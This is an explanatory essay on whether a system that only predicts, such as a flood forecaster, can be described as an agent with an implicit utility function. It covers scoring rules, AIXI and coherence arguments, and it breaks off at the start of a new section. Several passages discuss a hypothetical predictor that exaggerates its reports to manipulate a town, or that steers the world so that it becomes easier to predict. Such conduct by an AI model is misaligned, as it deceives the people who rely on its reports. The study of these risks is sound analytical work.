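# Implicit utility functions and implicit actions: can a system that only predicts be described as an agent?

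## What does it mean to give a system an implicit utility function and implicit actions?

Some computer programs only predict. For example, a flood forecaster takes in rainfall figures and river heights from several gauges every morning. Its only output is the probability that the river will flood the town downstream before the next morning. Engineers made it by fitting a statistical model to thirty years of records. It does not open sluice gates, and its designers never gave it a preference about floods or anything else.

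People still describe such programs as if they made choices. They say that the forecaster "tries to be accurate", and some mean fairly literally that it values accuracy and produces the daily number to achieve it. An implicit utility function is a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that an observer assigns in this way to a system that doesn't contain one. An implicit action is an output that an observer treats as a choice, although nobody built the system to choose.

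This is harmless as a figure of speech, but it matters because theorists draw conclusions from it about what a very capable predictor would do. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a major concern about AI systems that only answer questions, which is that the answers can still manipulate the world. The question here is whether redescribing the flood forecaster could ever support a conclusion of that kind. "Predictor" will mean any system that receives evidence and outputs a probability or a label, and "report" will mean its output, whether or not producing it counts as doing anything.

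### What the forecaster lacks

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the standard model of an agent in economics and game theory. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it uses observations to form beliefs, which are probabilities over the possible states. It chooses actions that change the state. A utility function assigns a number to each complete course of events, and the agent follows the policy (the rule for choosing actions based on its observations) with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

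Suppose a dam upstream has a controller of this kind. Opening the gate wastes water worth 10, a flood does damage worth 100, and an open gate always prevents the flood. If the controller assigns a flood a probability of 0.3, the expected utility is −30 with the gate shut and −10 with it open, so the controller opens the gate. At a probability of 0.05, the figures are −5 and −10, so the gate stays shut. The decision changes at 0.1, where the two expected utilities are equal. This controller has an explicit utility function, which is a ranking of outcomes that the system represents and uses to choose.

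The forecaster has the same observations as the dam controller, and its report is at least something like a belief, but the similarity ends there. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Advanced nonagent*, divides the standard agent's work into five steps: it observes, builds a model of reality, forecasts the effects of its possible actions, chooses among them by the utility of their consequences, and carries out the choice. The forecaster observes, has a model, and forecasts the river, whereas the dam controller forecasts what would follow from each of its own options. The forecaster has no list of options and nothing to rank them by, and it just computes a number that appears on a screen.

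### Loss, training and deployment

The forecaster's engineers have a loss function, which takes a report and the actual outcome and returns a number that is smaller when the report was better. A common choice is the squared error. If the forecaster reports 0.8 and the river floods, the loss is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04; if the river stays in its banks, the loss is 0.8², or 0.64. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that engineers usually define a loss first and then run an algorithm to minimise it. Flipping the sign of the loss turns this into a maximisation problem.

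That sign flip is where the word "utility" gets in. The encyclopedia article *Loss function* notes that the negative of a loss goes by different names in different fields, among them reward, profit, fitness and utility. So a minus sign and a local habit of naming are enough to give the flood forecaster a "utility function". The program has not changed at all. (The theory of scoring rules, which asks when a true belief earns the best expected score, gives the relabelling more content than this.)

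The forecaster's loss needs to be computed only during training, whereas the dam controller uses its explicit utilities every time it moves the gate. In training, a procedure runs the model on past records, computes the average loss, adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower it, and repeats. The engineers then freeze those numbers and deploy the forecaster, which takes in fresh gauge readings each morning and produces a report. It could not compute the actual loss at that point, because tomorrow's outcome is still unknown.

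Training and deployment also differ in what a report can affect. No output of the model can change whether the river flooded in the spring of 2004. Once the town reads the reports, though, a report of 0.8 may lead it to open a relief channel, and then the river does not flood. A commenter on the forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* puts the difference in symbols. Let $P_m$ be the distribution of inputs $y$ and outcomes $x$ that arises once people deploy a predictor $m$. If engineers collect data from that world and use them to fit a new candidate $\mu$, they are minimising

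$$L_m(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_m}\big[L(\mu(y),x)\big].$$

The candidate here can only fit data that the old predictor helped to shape. Replacing $m$ with $\mu$ gives $L_\mu(\mu)$, which measures each candidate's loss in the world that its own deployment would bring about. A candidate can now lower its loss by making that world easier to predict. The commenter grants that optimising this second quantity would produce the worrying sort of agent, but adds that doing so is really hard because it requires reasoning about how $\mu$ affects $P_\mu$. The flood forecaster's training is simpler than either case because all thirty years of records predate the forecaster.

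The worrying kind of agent shows instrumental behaviour, which means it produces an output because of what that output later makes possible, not for its immediate score. Suppose Monday's evidence supports a flood probability of 0.6, but a report of 0.9 would frighten the town into buying more river gauges. Reporting 0.9 raises Monday's expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.33. If the new gauges cut the loss by more than 0.09 over the following months, exaggerating lowers the forecaster's total expected loss. A forecaster that exaggerated for this reason would be manipulating the town to make its later forecasts more accurate.

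### Three claims in "it maximises accuracy"

The claim that the flood forecaster maximises accuracy can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about predictors comes from people switching between these meanings.

The training claim is that engineers ran a procedure that repeatedly adjusted the model to reduce its loss on past records. Anyone with the training code can check this. The claim is only roughly true of the forecaster, because real training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss.

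The behaviour claim is that, over some range of situations, the forecaster gives the reports that a maximiser of accuracy would give. An observer can test this on records that the engineers held back from training, without opening the program. The claim may not hold outside that range. Levine gives the example of a thermostat whose output someone rewires from a heater to an air conditioner, so that it chills the room it used to warm. "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" was true only of the old wiring. The equivalent change for the forecaster comes when its own report affects the chance of a flood. One program might estimate flood risk and ignore its own influence, while another searches for whichever report will score best, influence included. With a suitable loss and the same information, the two programs give identical reports on all thirty years of records, so an observer cannot use those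 records to tell which one the engineers have built.

The mechanism claim is that some part of the forecaster represents accuracy as a goal and compares possible reports by how well they serve it. Accurate reports don't establish this. An engineer could copy the forecaster's report for every possible set of gauge readings into a printed table, which would give the same reports without representing a goal or comparing possible reports.

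The training claim also doesn't settle the mechanism claim, in either direction. Levine says that a system trained by reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward scores its actions, often does not go on to seek that reward, especially when deployment differs from training. Yudkowsky describes the opposite hypothetical case, in which designers build a plain learner with no planning in it, but after an enormous amount of optimisation the best-rewarded policies compute consequences internally, outside the part of the program that the designers can easily see. The rest of the text therefore treats the three claims separately.

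### Why people make the attribution, and why others object

Once an observer has written down what a system maximises, they can use decision theory to derive what it will do without examining its internals. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, is an early and unusually open example of this approach. He studied collectives, systems some of whose components "can be viewed as though they were agents", each with a private utility function, while a separate world utility function rates the behaviour of the whole. The designer's problem is to choose the private utilities so that the whole does well. Wolpert's framework ties an agent's utility only to broad features of its behaviour and assumes nothing about what goes on "under the hood", because real collectives are too complicated for any tractable model to resemble them closely. He wanted it to cover spin glasses (disordered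 magnets) as well as human economies, and he kept the word "trying" in quotation marks. In the terms used above, he drew useful design advice from a behaviour claim without making a mechanism claim.

The same vocabulary caused more trouble in the debate over oracle and tool AI between 2008 and 2012. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky responded to a recurring proposal for an oracle, a superintelligent system that would only answer questions and so "wouldn't need any goals at all". He argued that it would need goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) is a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In it, he answered that such arguments assume an agent from the outset, and that most software is a tool, which displays its results for a person to use or discard.

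Karnofsky wrote that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as one could to any set of actions, but that its operations are not driven by maximising any single quantity. He called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. His own account of a tool does include a maximising step, in which the program calculates which route scores best. But the program does not rank the messages it might display by their effect on the driver, so nothing in its calculation favours tricking anyone.

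In a later article, Yudkowsky accepts that what matters is what the system ranks, and uses this point against a lazy version of the oracle proposal. A full agent restricted to text is still an agent, with text as its "motor channel" and its readers as part of the environment to optimise. A planning oracle is different because it picks the best plan on the assumption that people will carry it out, so it gives a plan no credit for persuading them. Both men's arguments depend on the mechanism claim, and neither counting output channels nor fitting a utility function from outside would settle which of them is right.

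Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that the rational, utility-directed agent began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Someone who applies that model to a flood-forecasting system may also attribute human wants to it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the phrase "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified, and think that current training methods may well produce it. If they are right, refusing on principle to attribute goals to a predictor would also be a mistake, because it would hide a real property of some systems.

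### The inference at issue

The argument from a forecaster's loss to its designs on the world runs as follows.

1. The forecaster minimises loss.
2. So it has accuracy as its utility.
3. So its reports are actions, which it takes for the sake of that utility.
4. So it will do whatever helps accuracy, including changing the world to make it easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues address this kind of reasoning in their proposal for a predictor that is meant to have no preference about the effects of its predictions. They list as a natural worry that a capable system trained to minimise prediction error might learn to influence the world it is supposed to model. They reply that the predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and that no signal ever rewards or selects it for the effects of its deployed reports. Engineers may not even choose between saved versions of it by their error after deployment.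 This removes a direct pressure towards influence, but does not by itself rule out a goal that arises by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue separately, under further assumptions, that such accidents are rare.

Each step in the list needs its own support. Step 1, that the forecaster minimises loss, is secure only as a claim about training. "Does training for accuracy produce a system that pursues accuracy?" discusses when the stronger readings follow. Step 2, the move from loss to utility, raises a formal question, covered in "How is a predictor rewritten as a utility maximiser?", and a doubt about whether the result is informative, covered in "If any behaviour maximises some utility function, does the attribution say anything?" Step 3, calling reports actions, depends on what separates a choice from a mere output, which is the subject of "When does a report count as an action?"

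The argument depends most on step 4. This step requires that reports can change the outcomes they predict, which the section "What changes when a report affects the outcome it predicts?" examines. It also requires that accuracy be one of the many goals that, according to a well-known argument, give a system reason to gain control. The section "Would a system that valued accuracy seek control of its surroundings?" examines whether it is. Even if both requirements are met, they show only what a system that pursues accuracy would do, and the flood forecaster may not pursue accuracy.

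## How is a predictor rewritten as a utility maximiser?

A loss with its sign flipped becomes a decision-theoretic utility only once an observer also specifies the options, what is uncertain, and what the system believes about it. The flood forecaster has no list of options, so the observer has to treat its possible reports as the options.

### Reports as acts

There are $n$ possible outcomes, numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$. The flood forecaster has two, flood and no flood. A report $p$ is a list of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to 1. A scoring rule is a function $S(p,i)$ that scores the report once outcome $i$ has happened, with higher scores being better. The translation matches each part of an ordinary decision problem with something in the forecasting problem.

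| Part of the problem | Dam controller | Flood forecaster, redescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Open the gate or leave it shut | Every possible report $p$ |
| States | Heavy water or not | The outcomes $i$ |
| Utility | Minus the cost of lost water and flood damage | The score $S(p,i)$ |
| Belief | Probability of heavy water | Probabilities $q$, given the evidence |
| Choice | Gate setting with the highest expected utility | Report with the highest expected score |

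The expected score of report $p$ under belief $q$ is

$$S(p,q) = \sum_i q_i\, S(p,i),$$

and the redescribed forecaster "chooses" the $p$ that makes this as large as possible. This is only a behaviour claim, so the program need not compare any reports or compute a score. There may not even be separate places in the program for $p$ and $q$. The forecaster computes one number, and the observer counts it twice, once as a belief and once as an act.

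Statisticians developed this framework for people. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the statistician Leonard Savage used scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, while others were applying them to forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the 2005 technical report that became their standard 2007 article, Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward that the forecaster wishes to maximise, and note that Bayesian statisticians often call scores utilities.

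In that setting, the forecaster is a person who has a belief and wants a high score, and someone else picks a scoring rule under which she does best by stating her belief honestly. With the flood forecaster, an observer has only the reports and attributes both the belief and the wish for a high score to the system. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to AI systems in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They state as an assumption that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model, so that it makes sense to call its reports honest.

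### When the best report is the belief

A scoring rule is proper if no report $p$ has a higher expected score than the belief $q$ itself, so that $S(q,q) \ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$. It is strictly proper if every report other than $q$ has a lower expected score.

Suppose Tuesday's gauge readings give a flood probability of 0.7, so $q = (0.7, 0.3)$. The quadratic score is $S(p,i) = 2p_i - \lVert p\rVert^2$, where $\lVert p\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. With two outcomes this equals one minus twice the squared error, so it is the forecaster's training loss, negated and rescaled. A report of 0.7 has $\lVert p\rVert^2 = 0.58$. It scores 0.82 if the river floods and 0.02 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. A report of 0.9 scores 0.98 if the river floods and −0.62 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.50.

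The logarithmic score is $S(p,i) = \log p_i$. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, where the outcomes are possible next words or word fragments. If a predictor believes that an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected logarithmic score of about −0.61, and reporting 0.9 has one of about −0.76.

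The linear score, $S(p,i) = p_i$, looks at least as natural, because it simply pays the forecaster the probability that it gave to whatever happened. These are the expected scores of four reports when the belief is 0.7:

| Report of a flood | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.58** | **−0.61** | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | −∞ | **0.70** |

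The expected quadratic score is $\lVert q\rVert^2 - \lVert p - q\rVert^2$, so it falls short of its maximum by the squared distance between the report and the belief. The expected logarithmic score falls short of its maximum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, which is zero only when the two are the same. The expected linear score is 0.3 + 0.4$p$, where $p$ is the reported probability of a flood. This rises with $p$, so the best report is 1.

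Engineers could easily make this mistake by swapping squared error for absolute error, because with two outcomes the linear score is one minus the absolute error. An ideal forecaster under this score would report certainty of a flood every morning its belief was above 0.5. Over a thousand mornings with a belief of 0.7, it would report certainty each time, and if the belief was well founded, it would be wrong about three hundred times. The town would learn from its reports which outcome was more likely, but not how much more likely.

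Whether a predictor reports what it believes depends on which utility function the observer has assigned to it. If it maximises a strictly proper score, it reports 0.7 only when its belief is 0.7. Under the linear score, 0.7 is a best report only when the belief is exactly 0.5, and then every report is equally good. A forecaster that regularly reports 0.7 therefore fits a linear utility poorly, so its reports do narrow the choice of utility function.

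Gneiting and Raftery prove, under mild technical conditions, that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex function $G$, which bends upwards everywhere. $G(q)$ is the score that an honest forecaster with belief $q$ expects. For the quadratic score, writing $q$ for the flood probability alone, $G(q) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. At 0.9 this curve has a height of 0.82 and a slope of 1.6, so the tangent there has a height of 0.82 − 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.50 at 0.7. That is the expected score of someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9, as in the table. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so misreporting always lowers the expected score.

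### Many utilities, one set of reports

This construction works with any strictly convex curve, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules. Under each of them, a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting its belief. If the flood forecaster reports 0.7 on Tuesday and 0.2 on Wednesday, the quadratic score, the logarithmic score and all the other strictly proper rules fit those reports equally well as its utility function.

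Strictly proper scoring rules can favour different reports when the predictor can't report exactly what the evidence supports. Suppose the right probability of a flood is 0.1, but the display can show only 0.01 or 0.3. The quadratic score favours 0.01 because it is closer to 0.1. The logarithmic score favours 0.3 because it penalises a report of 0.01 so heavily when the river floods. Real models have a milder version of this problem. Their internal structure limits which patterns of reports they can produce, so training them on different strictly proper rules may lead to different compromises. A very careful observer might therefore be able to learn something about the training rule from a forecaster's errors, though not from its correct reports. For this sort of fitting, Gneiting and Raftery recommend choosing a rule that suits the scientific problem.

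The other gap is larger, and it concerns floods themselves. Take any scoring rule and add a term $k(i)$ that depends on the outcome and not on the report:

$$S^*(p,i) = c\,S(p,i) + k(i), \qquad c > 0.$$

The expected value of the new rule is

$$S^*(p,q) = c\,S(p,q) + \sum_i q_i\,k(i).$$

The report $p$ doesn't appear in the last sum. As long as reports can't change $q$, that sum is the same for every report, so the same $p$ is still best. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* calls two decision problems related in this way "equivalent", or "strongly equivalent" if $c = 1$, and treats the difference between them as unimportant for most purposes.

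A forecaster's best report doesn't change if its score includes an extra amount that depends only on the outcome. If the quadratic score is increased by 100 whenever the river floods, a forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is 0.7 has an expected utility of 70.58 from reporting 0.7 and 70.50 from reporting 0.9. If 100 is subtracted instead, the figures are −69.42 and −69.50. The honest report is better by 0.08 both times, so the forecaster's behaviour fits a utility function that ranks floods far above dry days, one that ranks them far below, and one that is indifferent. This is unimportant for statistics, where the purpose is to get good reports, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a system would like to happen.

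Terms like $k(i)$ appear in ordinary forecasting, where scores are often measured against a baseline such as the long-run frequency of the event. If a river floods on one day in a hundred, the logarithmic score measured this way is $\log p_i - \log b_i$, where the baseline $b$ is 0.01 for a flood and 0.99 for a dry day. The second term is a $k(i)$. Under the plain logarithmic score, a confident correct report earns 0 whether or not the river floods. Measured against the baseline, it earns about 4.6 on a flood day and 0.01 on a dry one. Someone who read this score as the forecaster's utility function would conclude that the forecaster prefers floods, even though only the scoring method has changed.

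(Subtracting a baseline is safe, but dividing by one may not be. Gneiting and Raftery discuss "skill scores", which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the greatest improvement possible. These are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, although for the common version based on squared error, the advantage of shading one's reports becomes negligible over a large number of independent forecasts.)

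A predictor's reports don't fully determine its beliefs either. A reversed scoring rule could give each report the quadratic score of its opposite, so that a report of 0.7 earns what 0.3 would normally earn. The best report under this rule is one minus the belief. A report of 0.7 therefore fits either a belief of 0.7 with the ordinary quadratic score or a belief of 0.3 with the reversed one. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, an agent's behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal.

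If the river floods on about 70 per cent of the days when the flood forecaster reports 0.7, it is reasonable to assume that the report expresses a well-founded belief and to discard the perverse rule. The same records don't help determine $k(i)$, because the forecaster gives the same reports whatever $k(i)$ is. (The section "If any behaviour maximises some utility function, does the attribution say anything?" discusses whether this much freedom leaves the attribution empty.) But if a report can alter the probability of a flood, the last sum in the formula varies with $p$, and a forecaster that maximised expected utility would give different reports depending on $k(i)$ (see "What changes when a report affects the outcome it predicts?").

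### A predictor inside a universal agent

The translation so far treats each morning as a separate decision. A more ambitious version puts prediction inside a general theory of agents that plan ahead. The best-known example uses AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which would need unlimited computing power. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) starts from the view that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence can be described as maximising some utility function. He supports this view by working through several kinds of problem, beginning with sequence prediction.

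In each cycle $k$ of Hutter's framework, an agent outputs an action $y_k$, and its environment replies with an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. The reply may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's earlier actions. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward over its remaining lifetime, assuming it will also act optimally later. In general, this requires a tree of calculations that branches on every possible action and reply. Hutter first analyses an agent that knows the environment's true probabilities, written $\mu$. AIXI doesn't know them, so it uses a mixture of computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight.

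Hutter turns this agent into a predictor with the following substitutions, which he had already set out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

1. The environment contains a string of bits $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$, for instance 1 for each day with a flood and 0 for each day without.
2. The action $y_k$ is a guess at the next bit.
3. The reward is 1 if $y_k = z_k$ and 0 if not.
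4. The agent needs no separate observation, since its guess and its reward together tell it what the bit was.

All the planning machinery is still in place, but it has nothing to do. Today's guess doesn't change tomorrow's bit. It doesn't change what the agent will know tomorrow either, because the agent learns today's bit whether it guessed right or wrong. The best total is therefore just the sum of the best results on each day:

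$$\max_{\text{policies}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big] = \sum_{t=k}^{m} \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mu(z_t = y \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\Big].$$

An agent that looks ahead a thousand days and an agent that looks ahead one day both guess the more probable bit. Hutter notes that the optimal sequence predictor makes the same guess, and that the agent's expected total reward over $m$ cycles is $m$ minus its expected number of errors.

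With a flood probability of 0.7, this agent guesses 1 and expects a reward of 0.7. These match the best report and best score in the table's linear column, because in both cases the agent does best by giving the likelier outcome rather than a probability. To make the agent report as the flood forecaster does, one changes its actions to reports (in whole percentages, say, since Hutter assumes a finite set of actions) and its reward to a strictly proper score, rescaled to stay positive. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) covers this case because it states the choice rule for any set of actions and any loss that depends on the action and the next symbol. The problem still reduces to one-step choice in the same way.

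Hutter's next examples show how much the collapse depends on the outputs having no effect. Suppose an agent has to find a low value of an unknown function that takes one of the values 1, 2, 3 or 4 at each of two points, with all combinations equally likely. It tries the first point and gets 2. The expected value at the second point is 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next step stays at the first point forever. An agent that looks further ahead also considers the one in four chance of finding a 1 at the second point, which would lower the value by 1 in every later round. That is an expected reduction of 0.25 per round, which outweighs the expected increase of 0.5 in the current round if at least three more rounds follow. Planning helps in this problem because the action determines what the agent learns, whereas in sequence prediction the agent gets the same information whatever it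 outputs.

The result is also weaker for AIXI than for the agent that is given $\mu$. AIXI's mixture includes environments that respond to its outputs, and it starts with no information that its guesses don't affect the sequence. Hutter expects it to behave much like an ideal predictor in the long run, but he proves an error bound only for deterministic computable sequences, and only for a version restricted to looking one step ahead. That bound grows exponentially with the complexity of the sequence, though he suspects that a much better one holds. He leaves longer horizons for future work. An ordinary predictor avoids this difficulty because its formula doesn't allow the next bit to depend on the last guess.

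The embedding shows that prediction is a special case of the problem a planning agent solves, and that in this case the agent's outputs are the same as the predictor's. It doesn't follow that a program that handles the special case contains the machinery for solving the general problem. A pocket calculator can add two numbers without containing a solver for arbitrary equations.

The embedding also adds a reward input in every cycle, which the deployed forecaster lacks. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that AIXI in its original form models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and they generalise it to utility functions over the whole history of actions and observations. An observer could then define utility as the number of correct guesses in the history, with no reward input.

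Levine describes the opposite translation, from utilities to probabilities. In active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, the modeller writes an agent's goal as a probability distribution $g$ over observations, giving high probability to those the agent is meant to bring about. Any bounded utility function over observations can be written as $\log g$ plus a constant. If we ignore a separate term that rewards gathering information, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected $\log g$.

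This has the same form as the forecaster's expected logarithmic score. Both are sums $\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, an average of log-probabilities weighted by how likely the outcomes are. For the forecaster, the river fixes $q$, and the report $p$ can vary. For the active-inference agent, $p$ is the goal and stays fixed, while the agent's actions change $q$. Suppose the dam controller's goal distribution puts 0.99 on a dry town. At a flood probability of 0.3, its expected log-probability is about −1.39, and opening the gate raises that to −0.01. The forecaster can raise its own score only by changing its report. An observer therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether a system is fitting its report to the world or changing the world to fit a goal, without also knowing which of the two distributions the system's output can change.

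### The missing preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if they were maximising expected utility. People sometimes cite results of this kind as a reason to expect every sufficiently capable system to have a utility function, which is a stronger claim than that the system can be described as maximising one.

The theorem, as Levine states it, begins with a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over them, such as a 0.3 chance of a flood and a 0.7 chance of a dry day. The agent has a preference relation over lotteries, and the theorem places four conditions on it:

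- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** very small changes in the probabilities don't abruptly reverse a preference.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

If all four hold, there is a function $u$ on the outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected $u$ is higher. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, because $au + b$ with $a > 0$ represents the same preferences.

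The flood forecaster doesn't supply the preference relation that the theorem starts from. One can try to infer preferences from its reports by treating each possible report as a lottery over pairs, such as "reported 0.7 and the river flooded". On Tuesday, all of these lotteries contain the same 0.7 chance of a flood, because the report doesn't affect the river. The forecaster's "choice" of 0.7 over 0.9 is therefore between two lotteries that differ only in the report. Completeness also requires a preference or indifference between a 0.7 chance of a flood and a 0.2 chance, and the forecaster's outputs never compare the two.

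These missing comparisons also left $k(i)$ free to take any value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent has compared every pair of lotteries, so its utility function is fixed except for two arbitrary numbers. The forecaster's reports don't determine the scale, the value of $k$ for each outcome, or which strictly proper rule to use. Even one comparison between a likely flood and an unlikely one, with the report held the same, would start to narrow down $k$, but the forecaster has no output that could express it.

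The usual argument that outside pressure will produce the preferences, which a defender of the theorem might raise, applies only to agents that trade. As Levine describes it, an agent with circular preferences pays a little for each trade around the circle and ends up poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. The flood forecaster owns nothing and accepts no offers. Engineers do discard forecasters that score badly, which puts pressure on the accuracy of the probabilities but, if the scoring uses fixed past records, not on how a forecaster would rank a flood against a dry day.

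An observer can always stipulate the forecaster's missing preferences by taking the score as the utility and ranking every lottery over reports and outcomes by its expected utility. Any ranking by expected utility meets all four conditions, so applying the theorem to this one recovers the utility function that the observer assumed.

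## If any behaviour maximises some utility function, does the attribution say anything?

An observer who is free to stipulate preferences can supply them for anything, including things that nobody would call agents. Let $h$ be everything that has happened to a system so far, and let $a$ be what it does next. The observer defines

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system does } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

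The system earns 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could earn more, so it is a perfect maximiser of $U$.

A rock on a hillside meets this standard. $U$ gives 1 to lying still for as long as the rock lies still, and if someone kicks the rock, $U$ gives 1 to the exact path it takes down the slope. The flood forecaster also meets the standard, with a function that gives 1 to reports of 0.7 on Tuesday and 0.2 on Wednesday. If a bug had made the forecaster report 0.1 on Tuesday, the observer would have written 0.1 into the function, and it would fit just as well. To fill in Thursday, the observer has to wait for Thursday's report or run the program. The quadratic score, combined with a flood probability of 0.4 for Thursday, instead predicts a report of 0.4, so a report of 0.9 would count against attributing that score to the forecaster.

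Participants in one online forum argued over a version of this construction, in which someone wraps extra code around a program that has no utilities. The wrapper gives utility 1 to whatever the program is about to do and 0 to everything else, then picks the option with the highest utility. One participant called this utility function epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the behaviour without causing it. The program's choice has to be computed before the wrapper can assign the numbers, so the numbers can't affect that choice. The other participant replied that the function does determine what the wrapped program does, because the wrapper picks the option with the highest number. That is true only of the last step, and deleting the wrapper would leave the outputs unchanged.

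In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah responded to the idea that a very capable system will avoid exploitable inconsistencies, will therefore maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals in the world. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches forever. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that whatever history an agent produces, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

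The comment grants that Shah's argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against him, though saying that there is a force towards goals is weaker than saying that coherence implies them. Training that grades long-run results could be such a force, since it would quickly weed out twitching robots. That may well be right for many systems, but it is a fact about their training, and we would have to learn it from something other than the utility function.

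### Where the triviality stops

The construction works because $U$ can depend on the system's own outputs. It can fail if the observer may assign utilities only to final outcomes.

The dam controller's choice has three possible results: a flooded town (utility $f$), a dry town with the water saved ($s$), and a dry town with the water wasted ($w$). At a flood probability of $q$, leaving the gate shut has an expected utility of $qf + (1-q)s$, and opening it has a utility of $w$. Suppose a faulty controller opens the gate at $q = 0.05$, leaves it shut at 0.3, and opens it again at 0.9. If it maximises expected utility, the expected utility of a shut gate must be at most $w$ at 0.05 and 0.9, and at least $w$ at 0.3. Because that expected utility is a straight line in $q$, this is possible only if $f = s = w$, which means the controller is indifferent between floods, saved water and wasted water.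 Three observations can therefore refute the claim that the controller cares about outcomes and maximises expected utility, even though it still maximises its trivial $U$.

The restriction doesn't help with the forecaster. If utilities attach only to floods and dry days, every report has the same expected utility, because no report affects the river. Any behaviour is then optimal, so the attribution is empty again. To give it content, the observer has to use a utility function that depends on the report and the river together, as a scoring rule does.

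### Which goal, and which planner?

An observer also has to decide how well the system pursues its goal. Call the procedure that turns a goal into behaviour the planner. If the goal is $R$ and the planner is $p$, the behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$, and the observer sees only $\pi$. All of these pairs fit a forecaster that reports the flood probability every morning:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| The quadratic score | Gives the report with the highest expected value |
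| Minus the quadratic score | Gives the report with the lowest expected value |
| As many floods as possible | Ignores the goal and reports the flood probability |
| None | Reports the flood probability |

More records won't distinguish the four rows, because the report is the same in all of them every day. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this version of the problem well known in 2018. It differs from the trade-off between beliefs and scoring rules, where a reversed rule could make a report of 0.7 express a belief of 0.3. Here every row has the same belief, and we are unsure what the system does with it.

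A preference for simple explanations helps a little, because it counts against the third row, where the goal contributes nothing. But it barely separates the first two rows, which differ by a pair of minus signs, and it seems to favour the last row, which has no goal, over the first.

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) takes it as established that nobody can recover the exact reward function this way, citing Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) among others. The paper studies an observer who watches someone still learning what to do, and compares two assumptions about the learner.

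In the first, the learner's average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks to zero over time, so the observer can learn which action is best. But for any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is some learner of this kind on which the total error keeps growing in proportion to the time spent watching. In the second, the learner's mistakes follow a known pattern, in which mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. The frequency of each mistake therefore shows how much reward the learner loses by it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate the rewards well once a convention fixes their total. The extra information about the goal comes from an assumption about the planner. The flood forecaster always gives the same report for the same readings, so it has no pattern of mistakes to learn from. If an observer assumed such a pattern, the inferred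 rewards would come from that assumption and not from the forecaster's behaviour.

### Predicting new behaviour from old

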